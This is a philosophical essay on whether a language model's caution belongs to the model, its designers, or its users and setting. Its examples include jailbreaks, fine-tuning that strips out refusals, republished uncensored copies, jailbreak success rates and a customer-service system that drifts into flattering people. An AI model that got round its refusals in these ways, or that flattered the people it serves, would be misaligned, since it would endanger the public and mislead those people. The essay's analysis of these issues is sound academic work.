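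Another commenter replies that jailbroken models don't have this excuse, because they seem to know that what they are doing is wrong. We would call a man unethical if he fully understood what murder was and someone talked him into committing one without threats or rewards. The reply is fair for some jailbreaks but not all. Some jailbreaks tell the model a false story in which helping would be right, and a model that believes the story has made a mistake of fact. Others consist largely of gibberish, which can hardly persuade anyone. They are more like a drug that makes a discreet diplomat reveal a secret. His colleagues would attribute the lapse to the drug and wouldn't conclude that he had never cared about secrecy.

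The strongest evidence for the argument comes from the remaining cases, in which a model recognises the harm, has no false story to excuse it, and complies anyway. R1's ignored safety warnings come close to this. Even such cases are open to doubt, because people often do what they believe to be wrong, and we usually call them weak rather than say that they have no values.

Another reply is that a language model should not be compared with a whole person. People have impulses and half-formed thoughts, and higher controls stop most of them from becoming speech. If someone could switch off those controls, question what remained, wipe its memory and try again with new wording as often as they liked, they could get almost anyone to say terrible things. Few people would consider those statements a fair account of the person's values.

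This reply is a problem for anyone who wants to find values in the weights. If the model corresponds to the part of a person beneath the higher controls, the values belong to the complete system, including whatever planners, monitors and filters its developer has added. The stranger downloaded only the weights, so the reply allows that a machine could have values but comes close to implying that this file had none. Proponents of the jailbreak argument can add that users also jailbreak complete services, filters included.

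Supporters of the jailbreak argument should be more careful about using fine-tuning as evidence. If a brain injury makes a considerate woman callous, her family will say that she has changed, not that her earlier kindness was fake. Most people's values would not survive arbitrary changes to their brains, so it is unreasonable to demand that a model's values survive arbitrary changes to its weights. Supporters can concede this without giving up either premise, since both concern inputs. But then they can't treat the uncensored copy, which the stranger made by further training, as proof of what the original lacked.

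### Packed glasses and live wires

Philosophers have long discussed a simpler form of this problem, using glasses and electrical wires as examples. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, as a fragile thing tends to break when struck. On the simplest analysis, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do *M* in condition *C* if and only if it would do *M* if *C* occurred. By this standard, a model that would answer a dangerous question if someone added the right text seems never to have been disposed to refuse.

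C. B. Martin found a counterexample. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. In Martin's case, a device attached to a live wire senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire dead just before contact. Until then the wire is live, yet it would not conduct if touched. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis discussed this case and called such dispositions finkish because they vanish when tested. In another example, from *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, a sorcerer waits to change the inner structure of a fragile glass the moment something strikes it.

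Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described a more everyday case. A fragile glass packed in protective material won't break when struck, but most people would say it is still fragile, which is why somebody packed it. Johnston called the packing a mask and Bird called it an antidote. The packing blocks the process by which the blow would break the glass, but it doesn't change the glass itself, as Martin's device would.

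An object can also mimic a disposition it doesn't have. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it makes a distinctive sound when struck. Lewis imagined a man nearby who hates styrofoam and tears the dish apart whenever he hears that sound. The dish would break if struck, but only because of him.

None of these examples was about language models, so applying them to these models is an inference. If a model's caution is a disposition to refuse certain requests, a jailbreak looks like a mask, because the added text interferes between the request and the refusal without changing the disposition. A filter can be a mimic, because it can make a model with no disposition to refuse appear to have one.

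Fine-tuning fits neither pattern. It is closest to Lewis's example of how dispositions come and go, in which glass-blowers heat-treat a new joint to make it less fragile. Handfield's *Unfinkable Dispositions* calls the properties that actually help to produce an object's dispositional behaviour its causal basis. Heat changes that basis in the glass, as the stranger's fine-tuning did in the model's weights. The joint was fragile before the treatment, and the model may likewise have been cautious before the fine-tuning. On this account, neither a successful jailbreak nor a successful fine-tune shows by itself that the model lacked the disposition.

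A supporter of the jailbreak argument can draw on this literature. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that the packed glass is disposed only to break when struck without packing, and they deny that it is disposed to break when struck. By the same reasoning, the company's model was never disposed to refuse dangerous requests, only to refuse them when nobody had added a jailbreak, which is a much weaker claim about the model.

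The usual objection is that an identical glass, left unpacked, is obviously disposed to break. If an object's dispositions depend only on its internal nature, as Lewis believed, the packed glass must be disposed to break too. Two people can likewise run the same model file at the same moment, one with a jailbreak and one without. On Choi and Gundersen's view, only the copy without the jailbreak is disposed to refuse, although both have the same weights. Philosophers still disagree about whether dispositions have to be internal in this way.

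Treating jailbreaks as masks, like the packing that keeps a fragile glass from breaking, has a further difficulty. Caution matters largely because some people will try to get around it, whereas the importance of fragility has nothing to do with packing. A glass that breaks only when unprotected is therefore still a good example of a fragile thing, but a night watchman who turns away only people who don't try to talk him round is a poor example of a vigilant one.

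### How much it takes

The jailbreak argument is stronger if its second premise allows for degrees. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman stress that one thing can be more disposed to break than another, which the simple analysis can't express. Values can also be more or less secure. Almost anyone might betray a friend under torture, so doing so is weak evidence of disloyalty, but someone who betrays a friend to a stranger for the price of a drink probably had little loyalty to begin with.

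The best argument that the model's caution was never its own rests on how easily and selectively it can be removed. If a short piece of text can suspend the caution, or brief retraining can remove it, it can't have been very secure. If the model then writes, translates and reasons as well as before, its caution seems to have had little connection with anything else it did. A person's honesty affects what she promises, whom she trusts and how she remembers a quarrel, so it is hard to imagine removing it without changing much else about her. A value that can be removed on its own seems more like a part added to the model, as an armrest is added to a bench, than a trait of character.

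This is a good argument against calling caution part of the model's character, but a weaker one against saying that the model ever had caution, since a car whose brakes were stolen did once have brakes. The argument therefore works better against the claim that a model holds values much as a person does than against the more modest claim that its makers built it to promote them.

The effort needed to overcome a model's values is also harder to define than it seems, because it depends on what a person already knows. A jailbreak may take an expert days to find and then work immediately for anyone who copies it. The expert's effort is the better measure of how firmly the model resists, but the copyist's effort better indicates how much that resistance protects the public.

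Leading models were still fairly easy to jailbreak in 2025, as the developers' ten-try figures from Bengio and colleagues showed. Results also depended on who was attacking. Millière reports that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed to stop 28 per cent of attacks on StrongReject, a standard jailbreak test, when testers used the most effective techniques. It did better than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without the same training in reasoning. But on Gray Swan Arena, where members of the public try to break models, attackers succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o. Unlike testers working from a fixed list of attacks, they can change their approach when one fails.

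Evidence about effort is more anecdotal. The forum post on jailbreaking, which includes an example from December 2025, describes attackers breaking newly released models within a couple of days. A commenter says a well-known specialist still needs well under an hour. Neither is a controlled measurement, and a skilled attacker's best time is little evidence of what an ordinary user could do.

Testers who measure the attack rate on a complete service also credit the model with attacks that the service's filters stop. According to Millière, a separate program can easily detect attacks made of repeated or meaningless text, but there is no comparable way to recognise every request that exploits a conflict between norms, because such a request can look like an ordinary one. Developers can also change a model's internal workings to make it resist more attacks, but in the work Millière cites, the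 changed model refused many more harmless requests and attackers still found ways through. Doctors using the model in a hospital would notice the extra refusals, but a filter that caught only gibberish would hardly affect them.

Millière used R1 on DeepSeek's own chat site, so any filters there failed along with the model. Like the stranger, someone who runs R1's published weights at home has to overcome only the resistance that training gave the model.

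## The case that values are embodied through design and proper use

The modest claim, that the company built its assistant to promote caution, doesn't require the assistant to care about anyone. A sea dike cares about nobody either, yet people call it safe and mean something about the dike. Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, work out what has to be true for such a statement to be correct. On their account, an artifact *x* embodies a value *V* if:

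1. its designers designed *x* for *V*;
2. *x* can promote *V* when people use it properly, in suitable circumstances; and
3. *x* can do this because its designers designed it for *V*.

A dike embodies the value of safety because engineers design it to protect the people behind it from floods, and it holds back the sea as a result of that design. The legal standards for dikes rest on the same aim. A bread knife can kill, but it doesn't embody that disvalue because nobody designed it for killing. A faulty pacemaker doesn't embody the value of keeping patients well, even though its designers intended it to, because it fails to do so.

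The "because" means that a model doesn't count as cautious if it is safe only through ignorance. Suppose a company trains a model to decline questions about poisons, but the training has no effect, and the model gives no dangerous answers only because it never learned any chemistry. The first two conditions hold, but the third doesn't, since the training isn't what prevents the dangerous answers.

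Much of what a model does well embodies no moral value in this sense. Kroes and van de Poel give the example of a hygrometer, which measures humidity. A museum may use one to protect its paintings, but that isn't what a hygrometer is for, and a gardener who puts one in a greenhouse isn't misusing it. A model's fluency is similar, because people can use it to write a letter of condolence or a threat. Refusals are different if the company trained the model to refuse in order to prevent harm.

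Kroes and van de Poel concede much to defenders of neutrality. They doubt that being useful for something is a value at all, because a sharp knife doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to cut. They also doubt that an artifact's physical make-up alone could give it a value. They defend a kind of value that a thing has for its own sake but that depends on its relation to something else, as a wedding ring may be precious because it was one's mother's. On their account, a dike's value depends on its relation to the people who designed it and to their purpose.

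This explains why Pitt found no prejudice in the engineers' drawing of the Long Island overpass. If Moses chose the height to keep Black New Yorkers away from the beaches, and the height could do that, Kroes and van de Poel would say that the overpass embodies racism. But the racism would lie in the connection between the height and its purpose, and the drawing shows only the height.

### What the company wanted, built and got

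In 2020 van de Poel extended the account to AI systems, distinguishing between three values that people easily confuse. The *intended* value is what the designers aim at. The *embodied* value is what the artifact promotes by design when people use it properly. The *realized* value is what results from its use.

Van de Poel concentrates on embodied value because intended and realized value may have little to do with the artifact. Someone who has promised a friend a vase has a reason to guard it, but the reason comes from the promise and would be the same if the vase were ugly. Likewise, a company's good intentions are a reason to praise the company, whatever its model is like. Results can also be misleading evidence about the artifact. One fatal accident doesn't establish that a self-driving car is unsafe, because the circumstances may have been very unusual or somebody may have misused the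 car.

In the invented case, the company intends caution. If its assistant reliably sends people who ask about sedatives to a pharmacist, and does so because of the safety training, the assistant also embodies caution. A man who jailbreaks it and gets it to state a lethal dose has realized something very different, but he hasn't changed what the assistant embodies. If the raters had worked so badly that the assistant refused at random, then the assistant, like the pacemaker, would not embody the value its designers intended.

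A technology can also realize a value that nobody embedded in it. Van de Poel holds that machines designed to act on certain values embody them, while machines that pick up values from their surroundings initially embody none and may pick up bad ones. A language model acquires values in both ways, picking some up in pretraining and getting others from its developer, who adds them deliberately in safety training. So when a base model happens to warn a landlord that threats are illegal, it realizes caution without embodying it.

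The distinction also helps the company decide what to fix. If the assistant embodies what the company intended but people get bad results, the company can try to change how they use it, for instance with clearer instructions. If the training failed, instructions won't be enough, and the company has to retrain the model. If the assistant does just what the company wanted but leaves hospital doctors without answers they need, the company has to reconsider what it wanted.

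The company could abuse this account by declaring that proper use excludes every attempt to get around a refusal. Then no jailbreak, however simple, would count against the model. Kroes and van de Poel foresee this problem and say that designers can embody a value on paper by prescribing an eccentric way of using the artifact, but that doing so hardly matters if the aim is to realize values in practice.

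The dike example suggests a better approach. Dikes are built to withstand storms, so a storm doesn't count as improper use. If a school buys the assistant for its pupils, the school is the user whose plan counts, and a pupil who tries to talk the assistant into something dangerous is more like a storm. For the school, the assistant embodies caution only if it withstands a reasonable amount of such pressure. Somebody has to decide how much is reasonable, as lawmakers do for dikes.

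### One file with several use plans

The argument therefore depends heavily on "proper use," an idea van de Poel takes from two Dutch philosophers, Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas. In *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, Houkes (2008) defines a use plan as a series of actions that someone considers taking to reach a goal, including some handling of the artifact. In *Developing Plans of Use*, Vermaas and Houkes (2003) give the example of a blow-dryer. The plan is to plug it in, switch it on, move it so that warm air flows over the hair, switch it off and put it away. Using the dryer means carrying out such a plan, while designing means working out a plan and communicating it to others, usually along with a new object.

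On this definition, people outside the factory can be designers too. Houkes counts as designers the gardeners who discovered that beer keeps slugs off vegetables and told other gardeners. Society gives some plans a higher standing than others, usually because recognised designers made them, and proper use means following a plan with that standing. An object can have more than one proper use, and the same aspirin tablet may have two. Houkes and Vermaas (2009) point out in *Produced to Use* that aspirin is a painkiller for someone who takes an occasional high dose and a blood thinner for someone who takes a low dose every day.

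Van de Poel concludes that artifacts with the same physical structure but different use plans may embody different values, and he observes in a footnote that Ihde's school calls this multistability. An artifact can therefore have several stable uses and still embody values, provided that the values belong to the object together with a plan. Ihde's sardine can fits this account well. The New Guineans who wore it as a headdress and showed others how to wear it had designed a second plan for it, which the cannery need not have foreseen. Ihde had no ranking of plans as proper and improper, and perhaps didn't want one.

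Vermaas and Houkes (2006), in *Technical functions*, distinguish passive, idiosyncratic and innovative using. Passive using means following the plan that the designers communicated, as a customer does when typing an ordinary question into the chat window on the company's website. The customer has probably never read any instructions, but the chat window makes the plan clear enough. A doctor who sets a standing instruction to record doses exactly is also a passive user if the company tells customers they may set such instructions.

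In idiosyncratic using, a user departs from the plan for a purpose of their own and doesn't try to pass the new use on to others. A private jailbreak is a clear case. It affects only the outcome of using the model on that occasion, just as opening a paint can with a screwdriver once doesn't turn the screwdriver into a paint-can opener.

In innovative using, someone develops a new plan for using a technology and communicates it. Suppose a law lecturer republishes the company's file with standing instructions that make the model play an evasive witness for students to cross-examine. Van de Poel would regard this as redesign, even though the weights are unchanged. The stranger who publishes the uncensored copy redesigns the model more thoroughly, by changing the weights and offering a new plan for using them.

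A person who posts a jailbreak on a forum also communicates a new plan for using the model, and so seems to become a designer of it. This is awkward but less strange than it sounds, because the post adds a second plan that has no social standing and leaves the company's model and plan unchanged.

Whether the uncensored copy embodies a disvalue depends on what the stranger made it for. If the stranger wanted a model that answers adults without lecturing them, and gave no thought to poisoners, the copy is like the bread knife. It can help a poisoner but doesn't embody poisoning. If the stranger built the copy to help people hurt one another, and it can do that, then it embodies that disvalue, as the overpass embodies racism in Winner's story.

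However, not having thought about the harm is only a limited excuse. Van de Poel discusses a recommender system that keeps steering people into echo chambers. Because its makers never intended this, the system doesn't embody untruth. But once the harm becomes systematic, the designers have a duty to redesign the system, and until they do, it fails to embody values that it should. The same would apply to a stranger who kept hearing what customers did with the copy.

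### Whether a modified model is the same artifact

When the stranger trains a copy, the model in the company's own file remains cautious. It is less clear whether the copy is still the company's model, with changed values, or a new artifact. It seems natural to call it the same model because it still does most of what the original did.

But the hospital and the stranger both started from the company's file, and their copies are different things, since the hospital's takes notes for doctors and the stranger's answers anything. So the two copies can't both be the same thing as the company's model.

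Houkes distinguishes an individual toothbrush from the type that a manufacturer sells, of which that brush is one example. The company's model is likewise a type, and each downloaded file is an example of it. A file that the stranger trains further can remain the same file, as a car remains the same car after a respray, but it stops being an example of the company's model. In this sense, the company's model kept its caution even though the stranger's file lost it.

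Houkes and Vermaas suggest that an object stops being a thing of a certain kind when it becomes impossible, or at least generally irrational, to carry out the plan that goes with that kind. A car wrecked beyond repair is no longer a car, and toothpaste pressed into a crack in the wall has become filler. By this test, the stranger's altered copy is still an assistant, since people can ask it things and get useful replies, though it is no longer one that a school could sensibly let its pupils use unsupervised.

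The answer depends on how narrowly one describes the plan, and Houkes and Vermaas accept that plans have no sharp boundaries. They can't say for certain whether a tea bag dipped in a mug and one left to brew in a pot are different artifacts. Devices that keep gaining functions, such as mobile phones, are used in many plans, or have no clear part in any, and a general-purpose language model is an extreme example. Whether the plan is described narrowly or broadly, one can still say that the file embodied caution until the stranger trained it.

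### How a system can lose a value

In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023) says that an AI system "disembodies" a value if it originally embodied the value but adapts itself in such a way that it no longer promotes it under normal circumstances. This could happen to a customer-service program that was designed to be honest but keeps learning from its conversations. It might gradually learn to flatter customers because they give flattery higher ratings.

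Unlike that program, a downloaded model doesn't change itself, so calling caution "disembodied" in the stranger's copy extends van de Poel's term. The extension is useful because the word implies that the value was once there and can be lost without the system breaking down. But it also obscures a difference in responsibility. When a system drifts by itself, we look first to the designers, who could have restricted how it adapts or monitored it more closely. The stranger who trains the refusals out of a copy does so deliberately, and "redesign" is a plainer word for that.

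The hospital's case is closer to what van de Poel had in mind. The hospital trains its copy of the model on dictated notes only to get tidier notes. If the copy also becomes more likely to help with threats to tenants, nobody intended that change, and it may go unnoticed for months.

Van de Poel recommends that people monitor how such systems change and be able to reverse the changes, for example by having a system store earlier versions of itself. Users of open-weight models can already reverse changes, because the company's original file still exists and a hospital that notices the damage can go back to it. But the company cannot monitor or reverse what others do with their copies.

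### When the publisher invites changes

One reason for publishing a model's weights is to let other people adapt it, so the stranger's training may be part of the company's plan. Suppose the company's release notes encourage users to fine-tune the assistant on their own data. The hospital that does so is following the plan, and any effect on the assistant's caution results from proper use. Experiments have shown that training on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. If the company's assistant is vulnerable in this way, it seems to fail the requirement that it promote caution when people use it properly.

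A hotel might have the same complaint about curtains. The manufacturer treated them to resist fire, but its label tells buyers to wash them twice a year, which removes the treatment. The manufacturer would have a poor defence if it argued that the curtains resisted fire when they were delivered.

The company could reply that it published one file with two plans. People who chat with the assistant as it stands are using a finished product that embodies caution. People who fine-tune it are using it as material for their own product, and they are responsible for that product's safety. Van de Poel's account allows this, since the same structure can embody different values under different plans. But then the company can claim only that the assistant is cautious as published, and it can't tell the hospital that it is getting a cautious model to build on.

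Alternatively, the company could add instructions to its plan. Houkes imagines a driver who trades in her old car for a new one that is the same except for a catalytic converter. She fills it with leaded fuel, as she always has, and this clogs the converter. The poor performance is her fault if the seller told her to change fuel, but not if she had no way of knowing. The company could warn users that fine-tuning may weaken refusals, and tell them to test for this and restore any refusals that were lost. Fine-tuning without those steps would then be improper use.

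This answer is fair if it is reasonable to expect users to take the extra steps. If a small hospital has nobody who can test a language model, the longer plan is close to the eccentric kind that Kroes and van de Poel warned about, and the caution attributed to the model exists mainly in its release notes. It also matters how much of the model's caution is lost in fine-tuning. If the model still refuses nearly everything it should after ordinary fine-tuning, it has kept most of the value. But a model that stops refusing after an afternoon of training on recipes was badly made for this kind of release.

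What the stranger did is still not proper use. A licence may allow people to change the file however they like, but that doesn't make every change part of the company's plan for how the assistant should be used. The company invited people to adapt the assistant to their work and never proposed that they train it never to refuse a request.

### Klenk's objections

The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks an artifact's values should be based on the actions it makes more likely, not on its designers' intentions. He argues that if those intentions help determine an artifact's value when it is made, the artifact will keep that value whatever people later do with it, even in a world with no people left. It could lose the value if it stopped working, but it could never gain a new one. Yet people constantly give artifacts new meanings, as when they played religious sermons on portable cassette players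 or rebuilt ordinary cars as low-riders.

This objection works against the 2014 account, but much less well once van de Poel allows for redesign. The people who spread the practice of listening to sermons had designed a new plan for using the cassette player, and under that plan it could embody a new value. Klenk might still object that a plan counts only once people communicate it. If a thousand people each used a model as a confessor and never mentioned it, the model would embody no new value, however much this use meant to them.

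Klenk adds that values themselves change, so what is good today may not be good tomorrow. Van de Poel starts from this point in *Understanding value change*: if values change after engineers have finished a design, designing for values becomes harder. In energy technology, for example, sustainability became a core value only with the energy transition, according to *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023). A cautious assistant could become outdated in the same way if people came to think that adults should get a straight answer about medicines. It would still do what its designers wanted, but there would be less reason to call its caution a value.

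Klenk also objects that nobody can observe a designer's intention, and that the finished object rarely reveals it. A designer may choose a wooden part because wood is cheap, local, pleasant to touch or free of some health risk. An AI model's refusal is just as ambiguous, since the company may want to protect the public or only its own reputation.

Documents can help reveal designers' intentions. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, which answers Pitt rather than Klenk, mentions a computer-game environment for teaching girls to program, whose design documents name autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Klenk grants that such documents can reveal intentions but notes that they are often unavailable or lost. For some leading language models, they are public. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models, which explains why Claude should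 act in certain ways and generally puts safety first when aims conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganized in October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave and treats faithfulness to human intent as foundational.

These documents are better evidence than a slogan on a box. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, so the text is one cause of what the model does, which bears directly on the "because" in the definition. The Model Spec treats a user's instructions as usually the clearest signal of what that person values, within firm limits that OpenAI sets, so it also gives some guidance on proper use. But a company may have motives that it doesn't publish, and a statement of intentions is no evidence that the training worked, since the designers of the faulty pacemaker could also have written an excellent one. Where a developer has published no such document, Klenk's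 objection still largely holds.

Klenk describes a further case that documents don't resolve. A designer records what a prototype is for, and a manufacturer then reproduces it exactly for different reasons and records those. The two objects would be indistinguishable but have different histories, and it seems they might embody different values. This is common with language models, because anyone can copy a file perfectly. One person may store the company's weights for historians, and another may store them hoping to cause trouble.

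Under the definition, a model file that is merely copied still embodies the company's value. Both copies decline to write threats because the company trained the original to decline, and the wishes of the person who copied the file explain only why it is on that person's computer. The lecturer's evasive witness is different because the lecturer supplied a new plan, so two identical files may then embody different values.

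Van de Poel accepts this result, and dropping intentions altogether would create its own problem. If an artifact embodied everything it could be used to bring about, he argues, a bread knife would embody killing, and artifacts in general would embody far too many values. A language model, which can help with almost anything people do in words, would embody nearly every value and its opposite. It also isn't so odd for identical things to differ in this way. Someone who finds two loose aspirins in a drawer can't tell by looking which was meant for a headache and which for the heart.

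## The case that a model's values depend on its users and setting

Klenk's own theory leaves out designers' intentions and looks at what an artifact enables people to do. It borrows the idea of an affordance from the psychologist James Gibson, who coined the word for what an animal's surroundings offer it. A bench affords sitting to an adult, but a toddler may only be able to crawl under it. On Klenk's account, an artifact *x* embodies a value *V* if and only if:

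1. *x* affords an ability *A* to a set of people *S* in conditions *C*; and
2. there is reason to welcome *A*, in which case *V* is positive, or reason to oppose it, in which case *V* is negative.

An affordance depends on both the object and the person. The childproof cap on a medicine bottle affords opening to most adults but not to most three-year-olds, so nobody can say whether it is easy to open without saying for whom. If Klenk is right, whether a language model is cautious likewise depends on who is using it and how.

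This doesn't make values a matter of opinion, since anyone can check whether a three-year-old can open the cap. An affordance also doesn't disappear when nobody uses it. Klenk imagines a rifle 3D-printed on an uninhabited planet. Perhaps nobody will ever fire it, but a person who went there could. This gives a reason, which Ihde's argument lacked, to think that a model can have values while it sits unused on a disk, because what people could do with the file doesn't depend on whether anyone is running it.

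Caution fits the formula awkwardly, because a refusal mostly withholds an ability. When a man asks how much sedative would kill his wife and the assistant refuses, he gains nothing. But the same refusals allow a school to let its pupils use the assistant without a teacher watching. Saying that the assistant embodies caution therefore means claiming both that it gives the school an ability worth having and that it makes an ability worth opposing hard for the man to get.

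### Rifles, spoons and tables

Klenk's main example is the AK-47. The rifle makes it easy to kill people, and there is reason to oppose that, so it has a negative value whatever its designers wanted. A spoon can also be used to kill. Klenk cites an absurd film, *The Horribly Slow Murderer with the Extremely Inefficient Weapon*, in which a murder with a spoon takes many years. If all that mattered was whether an object can be used to kill, the spoon would be as bad as the rifle.

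Klenk therefore makes value a matter of degree. He would ask how many people gain the ability, how likely they are to succeed in normal circumstances if they try, and how normal those circumstances are. The rifle scores high on all three, while the spoon scores close to zero on the likelihood of success. A rifle shot into outer space could still be used to kill, but only in circumstances so remote that it plausibly loses its negative value. A model on a disk in somebody's desk is different, because plugging in a disk is ordinary.

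People may also feel drawn to one thing that an object affords and hardly notice another. Tollon proposes grading affordances by their force, from inviting to demanding. When British employers began enrolling workers in pension schemes unless they opted out, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37 percentage points. The workers could have joined before, but now joining took no effort. A refusal can also have this kind of force. If the assistant declines to write a threat and drafts a lawful notice instead, some landlords will send the notice because it is already written.

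How strongly a possible use attracts a person also depends on what they care about. In Tollon's example, a path through a forest is just a way out for one walker but the way home for another. A doctor whom the assistant refuses ten times a day will be much more interested in retraining it than a customer it has never refused.

Tollon ranks the AK-47 above a small handgun partly because its designers made it to be as lethal as possible, while the handgun may be meant only for self-defence. The ranking therefore depends partly on designers' intentions, which the theory was not supposed to rely on. Ranking the guns by range and rate of fire would avoid this problem.

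De Boer thinks both philosophers pay too little attention to the practices in which people use things. A table can be used for writing, sleeping or staging a fencing match, but academics mostly write on theirs. People who are skilled at a practice notice what helps them do it well. Someone using a microscope, for example, reaches for the focus knob and ignores the calendar on the wall. This explains why some uses become stable, and why fencers and academics settle on different ones.

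The norms of a practice don't fully determine how people use a technology. An academic who has slept badly may well use a table for a nap. Aagaard interviewed students about using laptops in class, and they said they ended up on distracting websites without feeling they had chosen to, though they knew it harmed their learning.

In the invented case, the hospital and the stranger have the same file but belong to different practices. A missing dose is an error in a medical note, so the hospital has a lasting reason to change how the assistant handles doses. The stranger's customers treat any refusal as a defect, so removing refusals counts as competent work there. De Boer's argument explains why each use would last but gives no reason to think that either is good.

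### One model and three users

Suppose the company offers its assistant on a website, through a paid fine-tuning service and as a download, all starting with the same weights.

A chat customer can get help writing a lawful notice to a tenant but will probably not be told the lethal dose of a poison. Someone who knows a working jailbreak might be told, until the company notices and closes the account. So the assistant gives most customers a great deal of valuable help, along with a small chance that a would-be poisoner gets help worth opposing. That chance can change overnight without any change to the model's weights. If somebody posts a jailbreak on a popular forum, thousands of people can do what only one expert could do the day before, and they lose that ability if the company blocks the jailbreak with a filter.

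As a paying fine-tuning customer, the hospital can make a note-taker that records doses exactly. The same service can also weaken the model's refusals somewhat, by accident or on purpose. The company's checks on the training data and the finished model make an openly harmful project unlikely to succeed, but they might miss a subtle loss of refusals. The remaining risk depends partly on the hospital, because the service is less safe without engineers who can test the tuned model and find out which refusals it has lost.

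Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model without asking anybody, or leave it alone. A school that installs the file unchanged gets an assistant that refuses as the company intended, and will keep doing so even if the company later decides that caution is bad for business. Someone else can train the refusals out of an identical file. An open release therefore allows people to keep the refusals or remove them, and often the same person could do either.

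Changing the file takes some skill and computing power as well as a copy of it, and experiments are needed to find out how much. But once the stranger republishes the altered copy, people who could never have retrained a model can download it. Strictly speaking, they get the altered model from the stranger rather than the company. The company would still be unwise to ignore this possibility when deciding whether to publish, because one skilled person can do the work for everybody else.

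The same goes for a real model such as gpt-oss-20b, which some people tune under Microsoft's rules and others on their own computers. On Klenk's account, the same model has different values for these two groups.

Klenk argues that an affordance requires both an object and its circumstances, and that neither has priority. This is his reply to an objection he anticipates, that the differences belong to the surroundings and the model has no values of its own. He is right that neither the object nor its circumstances could produce the affordance alone, but when an affordance changes, we can often tell which of the two changed. A new filter changes the chat customer's circumstances, while the stranger's training of the model changes the model itself.

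### Too many values

Van de Poel objected that on a view like this, a bread knife would embody killing. Klenk answers that artifacts may embody a great many values, but most only to a negligible degree.

That works for the spoon but less well for the bread knife. Most households own one, and most adults could kill somebody with it in a normal kitchen if they tried. Killing seems a minor fact about bread knives mainly because people rarely try, but Klenk's question about success concerns what happens when they do. He could reply that killing isn't among the affordances relevant to judging a kitchen tool. But he concedes that nobody is likely to define "relevant" or "normal" without relying on judgements about what matters, and he leaves both to people's tacit understanding. If the normal thing to do with a bread knife is to cut bread, then his account still depends on the idea of proper use.

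On Klenk's account, the value of releasing an open-weight model depends heavily on whether stripping out its refusals is a normal thing to do with the downloaded file. If it is, the release has a considerable negative value, however sincerely the company wanted caution. If it is a rare abuse, the negative value is smaller, though the abuse could still do great harm. Van de Poel can decide which values the model embodies without settling whether removal is normal, because the company never designed the model to have its refusals removed. His account therefore leaves a consequence everyone could foresee out of the model's values, even if the company has a duty to prevent it.

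Klenk acknowledges that the theories needn't exclude each other, since an artifact might get some of its values from its designers' intentions and others from its affordances. A company could use van de Poel's account to ask whether it built what it meant to build, and Klenk's to ask what the product it is about to release would let different users do.

### What keeps a speed bump in place

The French sociologist Bruno Latour made the speed bump a famous example of engineers delegating a moral task to an object. It makes drivers slow down near a school even when no police officer is watching. The philosopher Alberto Romele points out that it works only because the law protects it. Without that protection, an annoyed driver could remove it. Latour told a similar story about a car that he couldn't drive without fastening his seat belt. This irritated him so much that he had his mechanic disconnect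 the switch from the sensor.

People who download a model's weights can remove what training put there, even if the licence forbids it, so the model's refusals hinder only those who leave them in place. Customers who use the model on the company's website can't make such changes because they have no access to the weights.

A technology's setting can also supply a value that the technology lacks. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, discuss a program that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. The program may meet some mathematical standard of fairness, but several such standards exist, and they conflict. Whether the agency treats people fairly also depends on whether officials are allowed to depart from the program's advice, whether they care more about catching fraud or about avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal.

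Van de Poel defines a whole system, which may include people, devices, AI agents and rules, as embodying a value if the components that people designed for that value make the system conducive to it. Not every component has to embody the value. He first required that someone design the entire system for the value, but relaxed this because most systems of this kind grow piece by piece.

Suppose only doctors can log in to the hospital's note-taker, and a pharmacist checks every dose before a patient receives it. The hospital introduced the login and the check to protect patients, and they do so even if the model refuses no requests. If a staff member took the model file home, neither safeguard would apply there.

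The definition is lenient in one respect, because van de Poel judges whether a system is conducive to a value by what happens when people and programs follow its rules. A hospital with an excellent rule about checking doses would pass even if its pharmacists were too busy to check any, although he would add that the value was not being realized.

AI agents can't read rules the way people do, so their rules have to be in code. Van de Poel calls these rules technical norms and thinks they may sometimes be a better place for values than the agents themselves. Because some agents adapt as they work, he suggests making certain norms unchangeable so that the system is less likely to lose a value. For example, a company might let its assistant learn from customers while a fixed rule outside the model blocks replies that contain lethal doses.

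Norms that an agent cannot alter would help against drift, the danger van de Poel has in mind. They would do much less against the stranger, because the owner of the computer may be able to delete them. A norm, like a cap, is therefore unmalleable only for certain people.

### Limits in a contract

In a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, the limits at issue were in the company's contracts, not in the model's weights or a filter. In 2025 the Pentagon commissioned Anthropic and other companies to supply AI models for military use, under a contract worth $200 million according to the German broadcaster DW. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), named mass domestic surveillance and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement as two uses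 that the company had always kept out of its contracts with the Pentagon.

The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed "any lawful use". According to Amodei, it threatened to stop using Claude, to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its safeguards. Amodei refused, arguing that current AI is too unreliable to control autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values even where the law does not yet forbid it.

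Training a model to respect these limits on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons would be hard. Amodei describes surveillance as combining scattered records, each harmless by itself, into a full picture of a person's life. A model asked to match one address with one purchase has little reason to refuse. Only somebody who knows about the millions of similar requests can tell that they add up to surveillance. Likewise, a weapon is fully autonomous if no person approves its targets, and the model's input may not show whether anyone does. A contract, however, can cover facts about the whole operation that no single prompt contains.

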